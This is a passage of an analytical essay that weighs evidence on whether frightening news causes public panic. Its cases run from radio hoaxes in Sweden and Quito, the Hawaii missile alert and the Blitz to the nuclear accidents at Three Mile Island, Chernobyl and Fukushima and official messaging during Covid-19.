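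Other broadcasters were reporting widespread panic within the hour, and newspapers did the same the next day. According to one rumour, about 50 people were queuing for a shelter in Lund. Bennesved traces the stories of queues and flight to the programme itself. Journalists had picked up its fictional reports of crowds in Copenhagen and repeated them to one another as news. The broadcast may therefore have misled reporters most, since they thought the panic was real even if they did not believe in the accident.

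The power company also had something to gain if people believed the programme had done harm. Its managing director, Göran Ekberg, called the broadcast scare propaganda and said it had damaged the whole country. He wanted a new campaign to restore confidence in nuclear power.

Rosengren's survey is much better evidence than anything from 1938, but a survey can miss rare behaviour. If none of 1,000 surveyed listeners fled, the true share could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 people in an audience of a million. The survey rules out mass flight, but some people in Lund may still have gone down to a shelter.

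### Quito, 1949

The broadcast in Ecuador's capital suggests that such stories are not always harmless. On the evening of 12 February 1949, Radio Quito interrupted a music programme to report that Martians had landed. Its version of the play used Ecuadorian place names, and Leonardo Páez, a well-known musician and broadcaster, reported from a village north of the city until a ray supposedly killed him. The station had a reputation for reliable news. According to the College of Wooster, *El Comercio*, the newspaper that owned the station, had made the story easier to believe by reporting strange objects in the sky beforehand.

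Many people believed the report, and according to Friends of Ecuador's *War of the Worlds*, even the authorities seem to have. Rodrigo-Mendizábal (2021) describes terrified people filling the streets within half an hour. Some burned their belongings or threw money into the river, and others went to church doors to confess or to marry their lovers.

The station then admitted that the story was fiction. A crowd attacked the *El Comercio* building, which housed the station, and set it on fire with people inside. The Herald-Journal's *Ecuador Mob Kills 6 After Radio Fright* (1949), an Associated Press report, reported at least six deaths and said that the army used tanks and tear gas to restore order. *Time* reported 15 deaths, and Rodrigo-Mendizábal reports more than ten.

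*Time* says that people stormed the station when they learned that the broadcast was a hoax, and Rodrigo-Mendizábal writes that the attackers came from a part of the population that had quickly seen through it. If he is right, the people who threw their money in the river and those who burned the building may have been mostly different people. Both accounts describe the killing as a response to the deception, not to the supposed Martian invasion, so it is poor evidence that people become violent when they hear of a catastrophe.

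The fear before the attack is harder to judge. Nobody surveyed listeners in Quito, and the stories of burned belongings and hurried weddings are the same kind of anecdote that proved unreliable in 1938. The attack that followed is not enough reason to trust these stories more. But nobody has shown that they are false either, and the station may have fooled a much larger share of its listeners than Welles did, because it was trusted, used local names and sounded entirely serious.

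Wyss (2021), in *‘War of the Worlds’ 1949 radio play remake had deadly results*, writes that embarrassed security forces either refused to help the broadcasters or were unable to. Prosecutors then brought charges against Páez and the station's dramatic director.

### Hawaii, 2018

At 8:07 a.m. on Saturday 13 January 2018, mobile phones across Hawaii displayed an official warning that a ballistic missile was on its way, with instructions to seek immediate shelter and the words "This is not a drill." An employee of the state's emergency agency had misunderstood a drill and sent a real alert by mistake. The agency sent a correction through the same system 38 minutes later.

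People had far better reasons to believe the Hawaii missile alert than to believe reports of a Martian invasion. The message came from the government, North Korea had spent the previous year testing long-range missiles, and Hawaii had begun monthly tests of its nuclear attack sirens only weeks before. Some people still doubted the alert, because most sirens stayed silent and television programs continued as normal for a time.

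Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sorted thousands of tweets about the alert. During the 38 minutes, people mostly tried to make sense of the warning, passed it on, asked whether it was genuine or said how frightened they were. A study led by the disaster researcher Sarah DeYoung asked people about their emotions and actions that morning. It also found that people searched for information, and that many did not know where to shelter. Videos showed students running across a university campus and a man lowering children into a storm drain. The alert had told people to take cover, so running for it does not count as panic in the strict sense.

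The alert frightened people, and some stayed anxious after it was corrected. The psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver measured anxious language among Twitter users in Hawaii and found that it rose steadily until the correction. Among users who had been the calmest beforehand, it then settled at a slightly higher level than before the alert.

The *New York Times* used the word "panics" in its headline about Hawaii, almost 80 years after it had used the same word about Welles's listeners. None of these studies can show exactly how many people behaved badly, because someone lying in a bathtub with two children under a mattress is unlikely to be tweeting, and people who drove dangerously may not want to tell a researcher.

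Officials were slow to correct the alert, but they did not panic. The governor learned within about two minutes that it was false but did not say so on Twitter until 8:24. He later explained that he had not known his login details. The agency had no correction ready to send. Nobody there seems to have kept quiet out of fear of the public, but the delay had much the same effect on people who were saying goodbye to their families.

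### How far false alarms resemble real dangers

The four cases are evidence against the belief that frightening news alone makes people lose control. They also show that journalists readily report panics they have not seen. But they are weaker evidence about how people would react to news of a real and lasting danger.

Most listeners in 1938 and 1973 did not believe what they heard, so their calm doesn't show how people react to a catastrophe they think is real. The behavior of those who did believe is better evidence. If nearly 10 percent of the Barsebäck audience believed the report and nearly 1 percent acted on it, then about one believer in ten acted. None of them fled, which is still reassuring, but this evidence comes from a much smaller group than a million listeners.

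This objection doesn't apply to Hawaii, because many people there had good reason to believe the alert. But they had almost nowhere to go. The islands are more than 2,000 miles from the mainland, and the state had told residents to expect only about 15 minutes between a warning and an explosion. People who see no way out seldom flee, so the absence of mass flight from Honolulu is weak evidence of how people would react in a city with open roads and a day's notice.

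False alarms also end quickly because people check them. A listener in 1938 who turned the dial found dance music or Edgar Bergen and could stop worrying. In a real attack, the other stations would have confirmed the news, and each further check would have made the fear worse. People had no time to empty the shops, withdraw their savings or turn on a group they blamed, because those reactions take days and the longest of these alarms was over in a morning or an evening.

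The cases are more useful as evidence of how people react when they find out that those in charge have misled them. In Quito the violence began after the station told the truth. In Hawaii, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, tweets expressing mistrust of the authorities became a distinct theme only after the correction. Inventing a danger, concealing one and making an honest mistake are different things, but an official who hides a real danger to keep people calm should expect some of the same anger if the public finds out, just when he most needs people to believe him.

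## Forecasts of civilian collapse under bombing, and what happened

The Blitz, the German bombing of British cities from September 1940 to May 1941, killed more than 40,000 people. Generals, politicians and psychiatrists had been forecasting for twenty years that civilians under heavy air attack would panic and break down, and the Blitz tested that forecast.

### What the experts expected

The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that nothing could stop a large fleet of bombers. He expected such fleets to attack cities with explosives, fire and gas until the inhabitants rose up and demanded peace. Hugh Trenchard, who headed Britain's Air Staff from 1919 to 1930, claimed that the effect of bombing on morale outweighed its material effect by 20 to 1. According to *War on fear* (Burney, 2012), historians agree that he had no basis for the ratio, but it came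 up continually in high-level discussions of air power in the 1930s.

Politicians passed the warning on. Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Two years later Winston Churchill predicted that continuous raids would drive at least 3 or 4 million Londoners into the open country.

Psychiatrists were even more pessimistic. They reasoned that a soldier has training, a uniform and comrades to keep him at his post, whereas a civilian might have to risk death to keep a firm's ledger up to date. They thought that without discipline he would behave like a frightened child. In October 1938 eighteen psychiatrists told the Ministry of Health that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Based on the government's estimates of dead and wounded, that would have meant 3 to 4 million cases of panic, hysteria and other neurotic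 conditions in six months.

In *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of his official history of Britain's wartime social services, Titmuss (1950) reports that he found hardly any sign in thousands of government papers that the fear of collapse rested on more than instinct. The little evidence officials had came mostly from London in the First World War. On many nights in the winter of 1917–18, more than 100,000 people sheltered in underground stations from perhaps half a dozen slow aircraft. Officials took this as a sign of weak nerves, and in 1924 a government committee concluded that the effect of future raids on morale would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical damage. But most of the behaviour that alarmed the committee was sensible, because the stations were safer than the streets.

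Officials' fear of mass panic shaped their plans for air raids. In 1931 a committee suggested a police cordon around London to stop people from fleeing in panic. From late 1937 officials discussed bringing in about 17,000 regular troops to control the expected exodus and keep order at stations. While planning relief for air-raid refugees, the Ministry of Health asked the India Office for someone with experience in the "management" of large masses of people, and the India Office sent a retired inspector-general of police.

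### Fifty casualties a ton

The forecast of deaths looked more scientific because it came from multiplication. In *The Expected Attack*, Titmuss traces it to the sixteen night raids German aeroplanes made on London in 1917 and 1918. The Air Staff counted 1,088 dead and injured from 21 tons of bombs, or 52 casualties a ton, which it rounded down to 50.

The ratio was unreliable from the start. Another official source put the tonnage at about 24.5. British anti-aircraft shells had caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush to a shelter another 28. With those corrections, the ratio falls to 38 casualties per ton. Two of the raids accounted for more than 40 percent of the casualties, so slightly different luck on those two nights would have changed the result considerably. Officials also treated the ratio as fixed, although fewer people remain to be hit each day as residents leave a city.

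By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of 50 casualties per ton of bombs came from. They kept multiplying by it as the Air Staff raised its estimate of what an enemy could drop in a day, from 100 tons in 1924 to 644 tons in 1937, by which time it had Germany in mind. That year a committee assumed that a 60-day attack would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. Those totals match 600 tons a day at 50 casualties a ton, if a third of the casualties died.

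Better evidence was available. Across Britain as a whole, bombing in the First World War had caused 16 casualties a ton. In 1938 officials raised their working figure to 72 after three days of raids on Barcelona, in which 42 tons of bombs reportedly caused 3,000 casualties. About six months later, the Home Office received figures for nearly the whole of the Spanish war, in which 730 tons had fallen on Barcelona and caused about 17 casualties a ton. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry from Barcelona told the Ministry of Health that he had seen no marked increase in neuroses. Titmuss could not establish whether the lower casualty figure reached all the officials who needed it.

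### What happened in the Blitz

Titmuss compares the forecasts with the outcome in *Arithmetic of Stress* and in a chapter on mental health, *Argument of Strain*.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | Up to 3,500 tons on the first day, then about 700 a day | Under 10,000 tons from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities |
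| Civilian deaths in Britain | 600,000 in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Psychiatric casualties | 3 to 4 million in six months | No rise in patients at hospitals and clinics |
| People leaving London | 3 to 4 million | About 900,000 in the year to mid-1941 |

The forecast of deaths failed mainly because each ton of bombs killed far fewer people than expected. The committee's figure implied about 36,000 tons in all. Germany dropped about 57,000 tons on the United Kingdom by the end of 1941, though over a much longer period, and a ton dropped at night on a large city killed four or five people instead of the predicted 17. Shelters and evacuation, which the forecasts helped prompt, may explain part of the difference.

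The psychiatrists' forecasts were wrong. Attendance at hospitals and clinics for neurotic illness fell during the raids. In a sample of more than 28,000 clinic cases from 1940 to 1942, psychiatrists connected only about 3 percent with air raids, and at least a third of those patients had a history of psychiatric trouble. Suicide among women fell by about a fifth between the mid-1930s and 1941, but this is weaker evidence of resilience than it seems, because suicide also fell during the First World War in Sweden and Switzerland, which were not being bombed.

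People also kept going to work. The Ministry of Home Security found that absence for personal reasons depended closely on damage to houses and on nothing else important. A worker whose home was beyond repair missed about six days of work, which Titmuss considers a reasonable time to find a new home and gather the family.

In the spring of 1941, thousands of people in Plymouth, Hull and Merseyside began walking to the countryside every evening to sleep, which worried the government. But these "trekkers" missed no more work than neighbours who slept at home, except where bombs had seriously damaged their houses. The trekkers were afraid, but they were not panicking in the strict sense, because they had found a way to get some sleep.

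Londoners may have been too calm. At the peak, only about one person in seven in central London slept in a tube station or public shelter, and by November 1940 six in ten were sleeping in their own homes. In several South London boroughs in December, about half the people with a shelter close by didn't use it, although they had ample warning. The ministry estimated that using those shelters would have halved the number killed and seriously injured among people exposed to a common type of bomb. Before the war the government had feared that people would go down into deep shelters and refuse to come up, which was partly why it avoided building them. It let Londoners shelter in the tube stations only after people had taken the stations over.

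Officials had prepared for mass deaths and mob disorder, and the scale of homelessness surprised them. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms. The bombs drove 35 people from their homes for every civilian they killed, and by June 1941 about 2.25 million people had been homeless for a time. Planners had overestimated how many people a ton of explosive kills and underestimated how much damage it does to houses.

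### How steady morale really was

Titmuss was an official historian writing soon after a victory, and later writers have disputed his cheerful account. *Air raids and the crowd* (Jones, 2016) cites Angus Calder, who found evidence of "widespread fear and paranoia bordering on panic" in Britain in 1940, and Clive Ponting, who thought the "Blitz spirit" owed more to propaganda and censorship than to reality.

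There were also signs of hidden illness. In April 1941 Tom Harrisson, a co-founder of the social research organisation Mass-Observation, wrote to the *British Medical Journal* that traumatised civilians were going to bed and staying there, too ashamed to see a doctor. Several psychiatrists denied this. But a doctor near Bristol had reported more indigestion after raids, and researchers found that perforated ulcers became more common during the bombing. The ulcer findings are hard to dismiss as rumour, because a perforated ulcer needs surgery even if the patient would rather hide his illness.

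The official figures could easily have missed milder psychological trouble. A 1939 law gave compensation only for injuries with a demonstrable physical cause. A railway guard who suffered from shock after bombs fell near his train received nothing because the nearest had landed 350 yards away. Croft (2016) argues in a doctoral thesis that official policy helped to create the story that the war caused few psychological disorders, and finds that doctors at the time disagreed about how common civilian neurosis was.

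In *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, Durodie, Jones and colleagues re-examined wartime assessments and medical papers. They found little evidence that admissions for formal mental illness rose appreciably, but left open whether more people suffered from physical complaints without a physical cause, such as some kinds of indigestion. They also pointed out that civilians had little to gain by going to hospital, whereas a soldier who broke down might get away from the front.

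This evidence makes the legend of universal good cheer hard to believe, but it does not support the forecast. The psychiatrists had predicted that millions of people would be unable to look after themselves, which is much more serious than an increase in stomach trouble. It matters, though, that so many people got through the raids unhurt. A second study by the same researchers, *Public Panic and Morale*, attributes British resilience partly to people's active role in their own defence and partly to the fact that German bombers never managed a concentrated attack over a wide area. Even in Plymouth and Coventry, which had the highest death rates, bombs killed about 0.5 percent of residents.

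The Cambridge psychologist J. T. MacCurdy argued during the war that people who nearly died in a raid often stayed frightened, while those who heard the bombs fall at a distance and were unharmed often became more confident. When each raid hits only a few streets, nearly everyone in the city is in the second group. London's calm may therefore be weaker evidence of how people would react in a city where most of them nearly died.

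### Two British cities and a plan to bomb Germany

In the autumn of 1941, the anatomist Solly Zuckerman organised a survey of Hull and Birmingham that gave the government a direct study of how bombing affects people. According to his memoirs, the survey grew out of a conversation with Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's chief scientific adviser, who wanted a firmer basis for bombing German cities. Between November 1941 and January 1942, the researchers interviewed a random sample of about 900 dock workers in Hull, where raids had damaged roughly half the houses.

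The survey's design favoured a finding of calm. The Ministry of Pensions feared that asking people about neurosis would cause it and lead to pension claims. Zuckerman therefore presented the survey as a study of behaviour and promised that it would not leave anyone thinking neurosis was a natural result of raids. According to Burney, the interviewers asked about symptoms and habits, not about how afraid people had been. Because the raids came at night, anyone abnormally anxious during the day was classed as neurotic, but people anxious only after dark counted only if their symptoms were excessive.

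Even so, the interviewers found distress. The Psychologist reports that 53 percent of about 700 people in Hull had no symptoms, so nearly half had some. But the final report, in April 1942, found no panic in either city and no measurable effect on health.

Lindemann did not wait for it. On 30 March 1942 he sent Churchill a one-page memorandum, which Time.Graphics' *The Cherwell Memorandum* reproduces under the title he took as a peer. Its argument went as follows:

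1. The raids on Birmingham, Hull and elsewhere showed that a ton of bombs on a built-up area demolishes 20 to 40 dwellings and makes 100 to 200 people homeless.
2. A bomber would fly about 14 missions before it was lost and carry about 3 tons each time, or roughly 40 tons in its lifetime, enough to make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless.
3. Britain expected to build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If only half their bombs hit built-up areas, they would make 20 to 40 million people homeless.
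4. About 22 million Germans lived in the 58 largest towns, so most of them would lose their homes.
5. People in Hull had shown signs of strain after losing a tenth of their houses. Ten times the damage would break the spirit of the German people.

Lindemann's arithmetic was optimistic. By Titmuss's later figures for London, a ton of bombs destroyed about 10 houses and made another 25 temporarily uninhabitable, so Lindemann's estimate of 20 to 40 houses is about right only if it includes those that builders could repair. A ton made 115 people homeless in London, but 80 of them could eventually return. Two nights before the memorandum, British bombers had attacked Lübeck under a nearly full moon, in a raid that the Government of Canada's official history calls an outstanding success. They carried about 300 tons of bombs and made 15,000 people homeless, or 50 per ton, half of Lindemann's lowest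 estimate. Two other government scientists, Henry Tizard and Patrick Blackett, told him he had exaggerated the likely destruction by a factor of five or six.

The last step was the weakest because it did not follow from the others. Lindemann was right that losing a home hurts people badly, and the figures for absence from work support him. But the usual result in Britain had been about a week off work, and he had no evidence that ten times as much damage would produce revolt or surrender rather than just more misery. He was repeating Douhet's theory, which the survey he cited had failed to confirm.

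In a minute to Churchill of 6 April 1942, the air minister, Archibald Sinclair, called the memorandum's calculations "simple, clear and convincing", though he listed conditions that Britain would have to meet first. Bomber Command had been under orders since February to aim at the morale of civilians, especially industrial workers, so the memorandum cannot be said to have caused the area bombing of Germany. But it gave Churchill a reason to continue, and it made a policy of attacking people's homes look like the result of research.

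Bombing had not made the British demand peace. In May 1942 the Ministry of Information's *Public Reaction to German Proposals for a Bombing Truce* summarised reports from around the country, which suggested that the public was becoming more ruthless towards Germans.

### Germany and Japan

The United States set up its Strategic Bombing Survey in 1944 to find out what the bombing had achieved. In the summer of 1945 its researchers interviewed more than 3,700 German civilians from bombed and unbombed towns, using a standard list of questions, and compared the answers with official records and captured letters. A similar team interviewed more than 3,000 people in Japan that winter.

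The German results counted against Douhet's forecast of civilian collapse. Bombing made people tired, fearful and fatalistic, and it reduced their faith in victory and in their leaders. But they kept working as long as they had the means, and according to Aguirre's summary of the findings, hysteria and panic flight were rare. Morale did not keep falling in proportion to the bombing, and people in the most heavily bombed towns were not much more demoralised than people in moderately bombed towns.

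German civilians could not safely do what Douhet expected of them. The survey stressed the power of the police state, and a worker who went to the factory because he feared the Gestapo is not evidence of high morale. The interviews are also less reliable because Germans were describing their wartime feelings to the people who had just bombed and defeated them. These are good reasons to doubt what they said about loyalty, but they matter less to the finding on panic, because fear of the police would hardly keep a crowd in order while its street was burning.

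In Japan morale fell further. By the survey's estimate, 68 percent of people no longer believed in victory just before the surrender, up from 10 percent at the end of 1944, and more than half of these gave air attack as the main reason. About 8.5 million people left the cities. Some of this resembles what Trenchard predicted, but the loss of hope did not lead to an uprising, and much of the movement out of the cities was organised evacuation.

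The survey's clearest exception to orderly behaviour came from Tokyo, where American aircraft set fire to some 16 square miles of densely built wooden houses on the night of 9 March 1945. Clarke reports that the researchers found little chaos in the bombed cities of either country, apart from some uncontrolled flight from this firestorm. Disaster researchers would expect panic in these conditions, since the fires closed off one street after another and nobody could help.

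In *Air War and Emotional Stress* (1951), the psychologist Irving Janis examined the survey's interviews with people from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Many described terror when the bomb exploded and dread long afterwards, and some were ashamed of having left others behind, but he found little evidence of mass panic. John Hersey's reporting from Hiroshima, which Clarke also cites, puts more emphasis on resignation and depression. Both accounts rely on survivors, and few people near the centre lived.

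People who sit in quiet resignation by a river with terrible burns have not panicked, but they are not carrying on and recovering either. The evidence from the worst attacks therefore supports the claim that crowds stay mostly orderly better than it supports the broader claim that the public is resilient.

### Wrong about panic, early about death

Interwar experts overestimated both the panic and the deaths that bombing would cause in Britain. The 1937 committee's figures came to 10,000 deaths a day, while the Blitz killed fewer than 200 a day on average. But by 1945 the committee's estimate, unlike the forecasts of panic, was too low for what bombers could do to a city in one day. The Tokyo raid killed at least 80,000 people in a night, and a single atomic bomb had killed about 140,000 in Hiroshima by the end of that year.

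The forecast of panic failed in London, where each raid spared most people, and apart from some of the flight in Tokyo, it also failed in cities where a single later raid killed tens of thousands. A British official looking back in the summer of 1941 would have been right to expect calm in the next city. He could also reasonably have decided that the experts had been wrong about everything, but London's calm was no guide to how many people the next bomb would kill.

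## Fear, secrecy and harm in nuclear accidents and Covid-19

Londoners in the Blitz could judge the danger by looking at the street outside. Nobody can see or feel radiation at the doses most people receive from a damaged reactor, so families nearby depend on what the operating company and the government tell them. A new virus is just as invisible at first. In three nuclear accidents, and again in early 2020, people in charge softened or held back bad news, often because they feared the public's reaction. But fear also did harm in some of these cases, which counts against the view that the public can always cope with the truth.

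### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. According to Clarke, the utility's representatives failed to tell even government officials how serious the situation was, because they were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern".

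A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny found that the company was slow to confirm bad news and that within three days it had lost credibility with officials and journalists. Some of the inaccurate information came from honest ignorance, since engineers did not learn how much of the core had melted until they could look inside years later.

On the third day Governor Dick Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. He had considered evacuating everyone. TribLive quotes his explanation that "even a planned evacuation can cause panic, injury and loss of lives".

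The governor had advised about 3,400 people to leave, according to NIRS, an American group that campaigns against nuclear power. *Research Information Letter # 82* (Budnitz, 1980), a memorandum for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimates that about 42 times as many left, some 144,000 people, or 39 percent of everyone within 15 miles. The estimate comes from a telephone survey of about 1,500 households a few months later, and other surveys gave somewhat higher figures. NIRS gives a total of up to 200,000 and the same 39 percent, but both numbers can be right only if many of the 200,000 lived more than 15 miles away.

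The people who left travelled 100 miles on average, stayed away for about five days, and mostly went to friends or relatives. That behaviour doesn't fit well with the term "panic-stricken", which ETHW's *Panic at Three Mile Island*, an article on a website about the history of engineering, uses to describe them. Budnitz put the accident's net cost to people within 15 miles at $9 million, including lost wages, lost business and the expense of leaving. That was a modest cost for caution, given that the government's nuclear engineers spent the weekend worrying that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. The engineers had miscalculated, but nobody living nearby could have known that.

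Distrust explains the departures better than panic does. One woman told *Time* that she had always believed the company when it said the plant was safe, but no longer did. Her next-door neighbour, a computer technician named Karl Krodel, had packed but would not leave until the authorities told him to. Both behaved sensibly, and they differed mainly in how much they still trusted official advice.

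Kemeny's commission concluded that the radiation would cause either no cancers or too few to detect, and that the accident's main effect on health was mental distress. The distress was worst among people living within five miles and parents of preschool children. The commission called it short-lived, and *Health effects of the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island* reports that it passed in every group studied except the plant's workers. But the psychiatric epidemiologist Evelyn Bromet later found that mothers of young children near the plant had more anxiety and depression than a comparison group in the year after the accident.

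The company's evasions made this distress worse but did not cause all of it. An honest company with perfect instruments would have had to announce that half the core had melted, which would also have frightened people. Candour might have shortened the confusion and left residents with someone they could believe when the danger was over.

### Chernobyl, 1986

Soviet secrecy did far more harm, because people went on breathing, eating and drinking what the reactor had released. The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, happened early on 26 April 1986. In Pripyat, the nearby town where the plant's workers lived, children played outdoors that day. The authorities evacuated nearly 50,000 people about 36 hours after the explosion. The evacuation used more than a thousand buses and took a few hours, without notable disorder. Moscow announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after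 a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout, and the May Day parade in Kyiv went ahead as usual.

Soviet leaders worried about panic, but they also habitually concealed accidents and had a reputation to protect, so fear of the public can't fully explain their secrecy.

The delay mattered mostly because children kept drinking contaminated milk. Radioactive iodine fell on pasture, and cows ate the grass. The thyroid stores iodine, and a child's small thyroid receives a large dose. Half of this kind of iodine decays every eight days, so only a sixteenth is left after 32 days. A simple, prompt instruction to stop giving children fresh milk would therefore have prevented much of the exposure. By 2005 doctors had found more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people who were under 18 in the affected regions at the time of the accident, and 15 of these people had died. The United Nations committee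 on the effects of radiation attributes a large share of the cancers to contaminated milk. Poland, which received less fallout, began handing out protective iodine on 29 April and gave it to more than 10 million children.

In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three most affected countries, called the accident's effect on mental health its largest public health problem to date. Radiation sickness had killed 28 emergency workers in the first months. The forum estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 people with the highest exposure. Critics objected that this estimate left out people elsewhere in Europe who had received small doses, and estimates that include them are much higher. All these estimates have to be calculated, because nobody can pick out a few thousand extra cancers among the many that would have occurred anyway.

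People who think the fear of radiation is worse than radiation often quote the forum's statement about mental health. That statement compares how many people were affected, not how seriously, and anxiety in a great many adults does not outweigh cancer in a child. The forum also attributed the distress only partly to fear. Other causes were the relocation of more than 300,000 people, the collapse of the Soviet Union and its economy, and a system of benefits that had taught people to think of themselves as invalids. Many also distrusted the government too much to believe it when it told them, correctly, that their own dose was low.

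Fear did its clearest harm far from Chernobyl, in Greece, where the average radiation dose was too small to endanger an unborn child. The epidemiologist Dimitrios Trichopoulos and his colleagues (1987) studied births there and estimated that 23 percent of early pregnancies at the time of the accident ended in abortion because of the perceived risk, including about 2,500 that the women had wanted. Many obstetricians also thought at first that abortion was prudent, and the profession took a few weeks to correct itself. More accurate information would have helped both the women and their doctors.

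### Fukushima, 2011

Japan's government had a computer system, called SPEEDI, for forecasting where the wind would carry a radioactive release, but did not publish the forecasts when people most needed them. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down over the next few days. SPEEDI normally required data on how much radiation was escaping, but the plant's monitors had failed, so officials had to enter an assumed amount. The results could suggest which way the plume would go but not how dangerous it was.

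The government published nothing from the system until 23 March. By then thousands of people from the coastal town of Namie had fled northwest to the Tsushima district, which lay under the plume, and had stayed there for several days. In May, Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister, said that officials had held back some results because they feared causing panic.

The government's investigators thought the withheld forecasts could have helped towns choose a better direction and time to leave, while a parliamentary commission thought they were too unreliable for that. The UN radiation committee has found no illness among residents that it can attribute to radiation, so the secrecy probably did more damage to trust than to health. The plant's owner, TEPCO, damaged trust further by taking two months to admit that the reactors had melted down. In 2016 it acknowledged that its president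 had told staff not to use the word "meltdown".

The evacuation killed far more people than the radiation did. Fukushima Prefecture has attributed more than 2,300 deaths to indirect effects of the disaster, such as exhaustion, interrupted medical care and suicide. Japan's government has accepted one death from radiation, a worker with lung cancer. Some of the 2,300 deaths resulted from the earthquake and tsunami rather than the evacuation. But neighbouring Miyagi Prefecture, where the tsunami killed several times as many people, counted fewer than 1,000 indirect deaths, which suggests that the nuclear accident accounts for most of the difference.

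Old and ill people suffered the most. Around 50 hospital patients and nursing-home residents died during or soon after hurried transfers, some after hours on buses without medical care. The epidemiologist Shuhei Nomura and his colleagues (2013) followed the residents of five nursing homes in Minamisoma. Their death rate after the evacuation was 2.7 times what it had been before. The rate varied widely between homes, and the researchers thought that careful preparation and good care where the residents arrived explained much of the variation.

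The low toll from radiation is partly the result of the evacuation, so comparing 2,300 deaths with one doesn't show that everyone should have stayed. The UN committee estimated that leaving spared some adults a dose of up to 50 millisieverts. By the usual rule of thumb, a 5 percent chance of fatal cancer per 1,000 millisieverts, that dose would eventually kill two or three people in every 1,000. Avoiding that risk is worth some trouble for a healthy 30-year-old. But a long bus ride might kill an 88-year-old who needs a drip the same night, and she would probably die of something else before such a cancer appeared.

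Most of the 2,300 deaths therefore resulted from official decisions, though ordinary people's fear played some part. Minamisoma ran short of food and fuel because lorry drivers would not go there, and its mayor appealed for help on YouTube. Officials did not know how much worse the accident would become when they ordered people out on 11 and 12 March, but they had much less excuse for having no plan to move frail people safely or shelter them where they were.

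Thornburgh had been right that evacuations can kill people. He was wrong to put panic first among the reasons.

### Playing down a pandemic

Several politicians who played down Covid-19 said afterwards that they had wanted to avoid panic. In February 2020 President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than flu, while assuring Americans that it was under control. In March he told Woodward that he liked playing it down "because I don't want to create a panic". Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York, encouraged people to go on with their lives and later gave the same reason. Both men also had economies to protect, and Trump had an election to win, so fear of panic may have been an excuse.

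When Americans learned how serious the danger was, most of them stayed at home without being told to. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (2020) used mobile phone data to compare visits to nearby businesses on either side of a border where only one local government had ordered people to stay at home. Visits fell by about 60 percentage points, and legal orders explained only 7 of them. Most of the rest came from people's own caution. Fear had roughly the effect a health minister would have wanted, but it also emptied restaurants that would have gone bankrupt even without a lockdown.

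The British government worried less that people would panic than that they would tire of restrictions. On 9 March 2020 Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, warned that this would happen if the government imposed restrictions too early. The idea became known as "behavioural fatigue", and more than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking for the evidence behind it. No strong evidence appeared. In November 2025 the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the idea had no grounding in behavioural science and had been damaging.

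A later study of 14 countries by Anna Petherick and colleagues (2021) found that people kept their distance somewhat less as the months passed, but wore masks more. Fatigue was therefore real, but it was mild and gradual, which makes it a poor reason to delay action by a week. If infections double every four days, 1,000 infections on one Monday become about 3,400 by the next.

The theory of fatigue was one of several causes of the delay. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* lists others, including "misleading assurances" from the health department and a general belief that the country was well prepared. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, ministers discussed Covid-19 only under "any other business" until late February, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*. Pym's BBC report, *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, adds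 that scientific advisers did not know how widely the virus was already spreading, and that Whitty did not want Britain to be the first country to give up trying to contain it. These causes look much more like normalcy bias among people who had every chance to know better than like panic or fear of panic.

The government then turned to frightening people. In a paper of 22 March, its behavioural advisers suggested, among other options, using "hard-hitting emotional messaging" to make complacent people feel more threatened. The slogan that spring was to stay at home, protect the National Health Service (NHS) and save lives. The Independent's *Government’s ‘stay at home’ messaging may have cost thousands of lives* (2026), citing a later volume of the inquiry, reports that Cabinet Office officials wrote the slogan without asking health leaders. Some people with heart attacks stayed away from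 hospital because they were afraid of catching the virus, did not want to burden the NHS or thought it was closed to them.

The message asked people to cooperate, and they did, but nobody had made clear enough when they should stop.

Officials also weakened their own authority by breaking the rules. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, found that this "undermined public confidence" and increased the risk that others would not comply. A survey study in *The Lancet* by Daisy Fancourt and colleagues (2020) supports her finding on confidence. Confidence in the government fell sharply in England after newspapers revealed in May 2020 that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had driven across England during the lockdown. Scottish and Welsh respondents' confidence in their own governments did not fall in the same way, so general weariness with the pandemic is unlikely to explain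 the drop.

### The predicted mental health crisis

Early in the pandemic, many psychiatrists and journalists predicted a wave of mental illness, much as psychiatrists had before the Blitz. The best test compares the same people before and during the pandemic, because a survey begun during it can't show what has changed. Ying Sun and colleagues (2023), in the *BMJ*, combined results from 134 groups of people studied in this way. In the general population, they found no clear change in anxiety or overall mental health, and a very small increase in symptoms of depression.

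Some groups fared worse. Women's symptoms increased slightly on all three measures, as did depression among older adults, university students, and sexual and gender minorities. Nearly all the studies came from high-income and upper-middle-income countries, so they provide little evidence about families in poor countries for whom a lockdown meant going hungry.

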